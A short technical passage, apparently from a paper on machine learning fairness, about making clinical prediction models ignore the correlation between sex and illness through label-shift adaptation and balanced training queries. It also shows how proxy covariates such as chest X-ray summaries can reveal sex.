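Label-shift adaptation can be made to ignore the correlation. The clinic could set the group frequencies so that sex and illness are unrelated, instead of estimating them. Both patients would then get a probability of 50% if half of all patients are ill. This would lower average accuracy whenever the real correlation was informative. The balanced queries that Harutyunyan and colleagues used in training have a similar purpose, because they reward a model for ignoring a correlation in its context. Both approaches require people to choose the correlation in advance and annotate it.

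Removing a covariate from every set that EACS considers may not be enough, because other covariates can reveal the same information. Sun and colleagues identified patients' sex from numerical summaries of chest X-rays with over 95% accuracy. A model given such summaries could therefore use the correlation between sex and illness even if the data had no column for sex.
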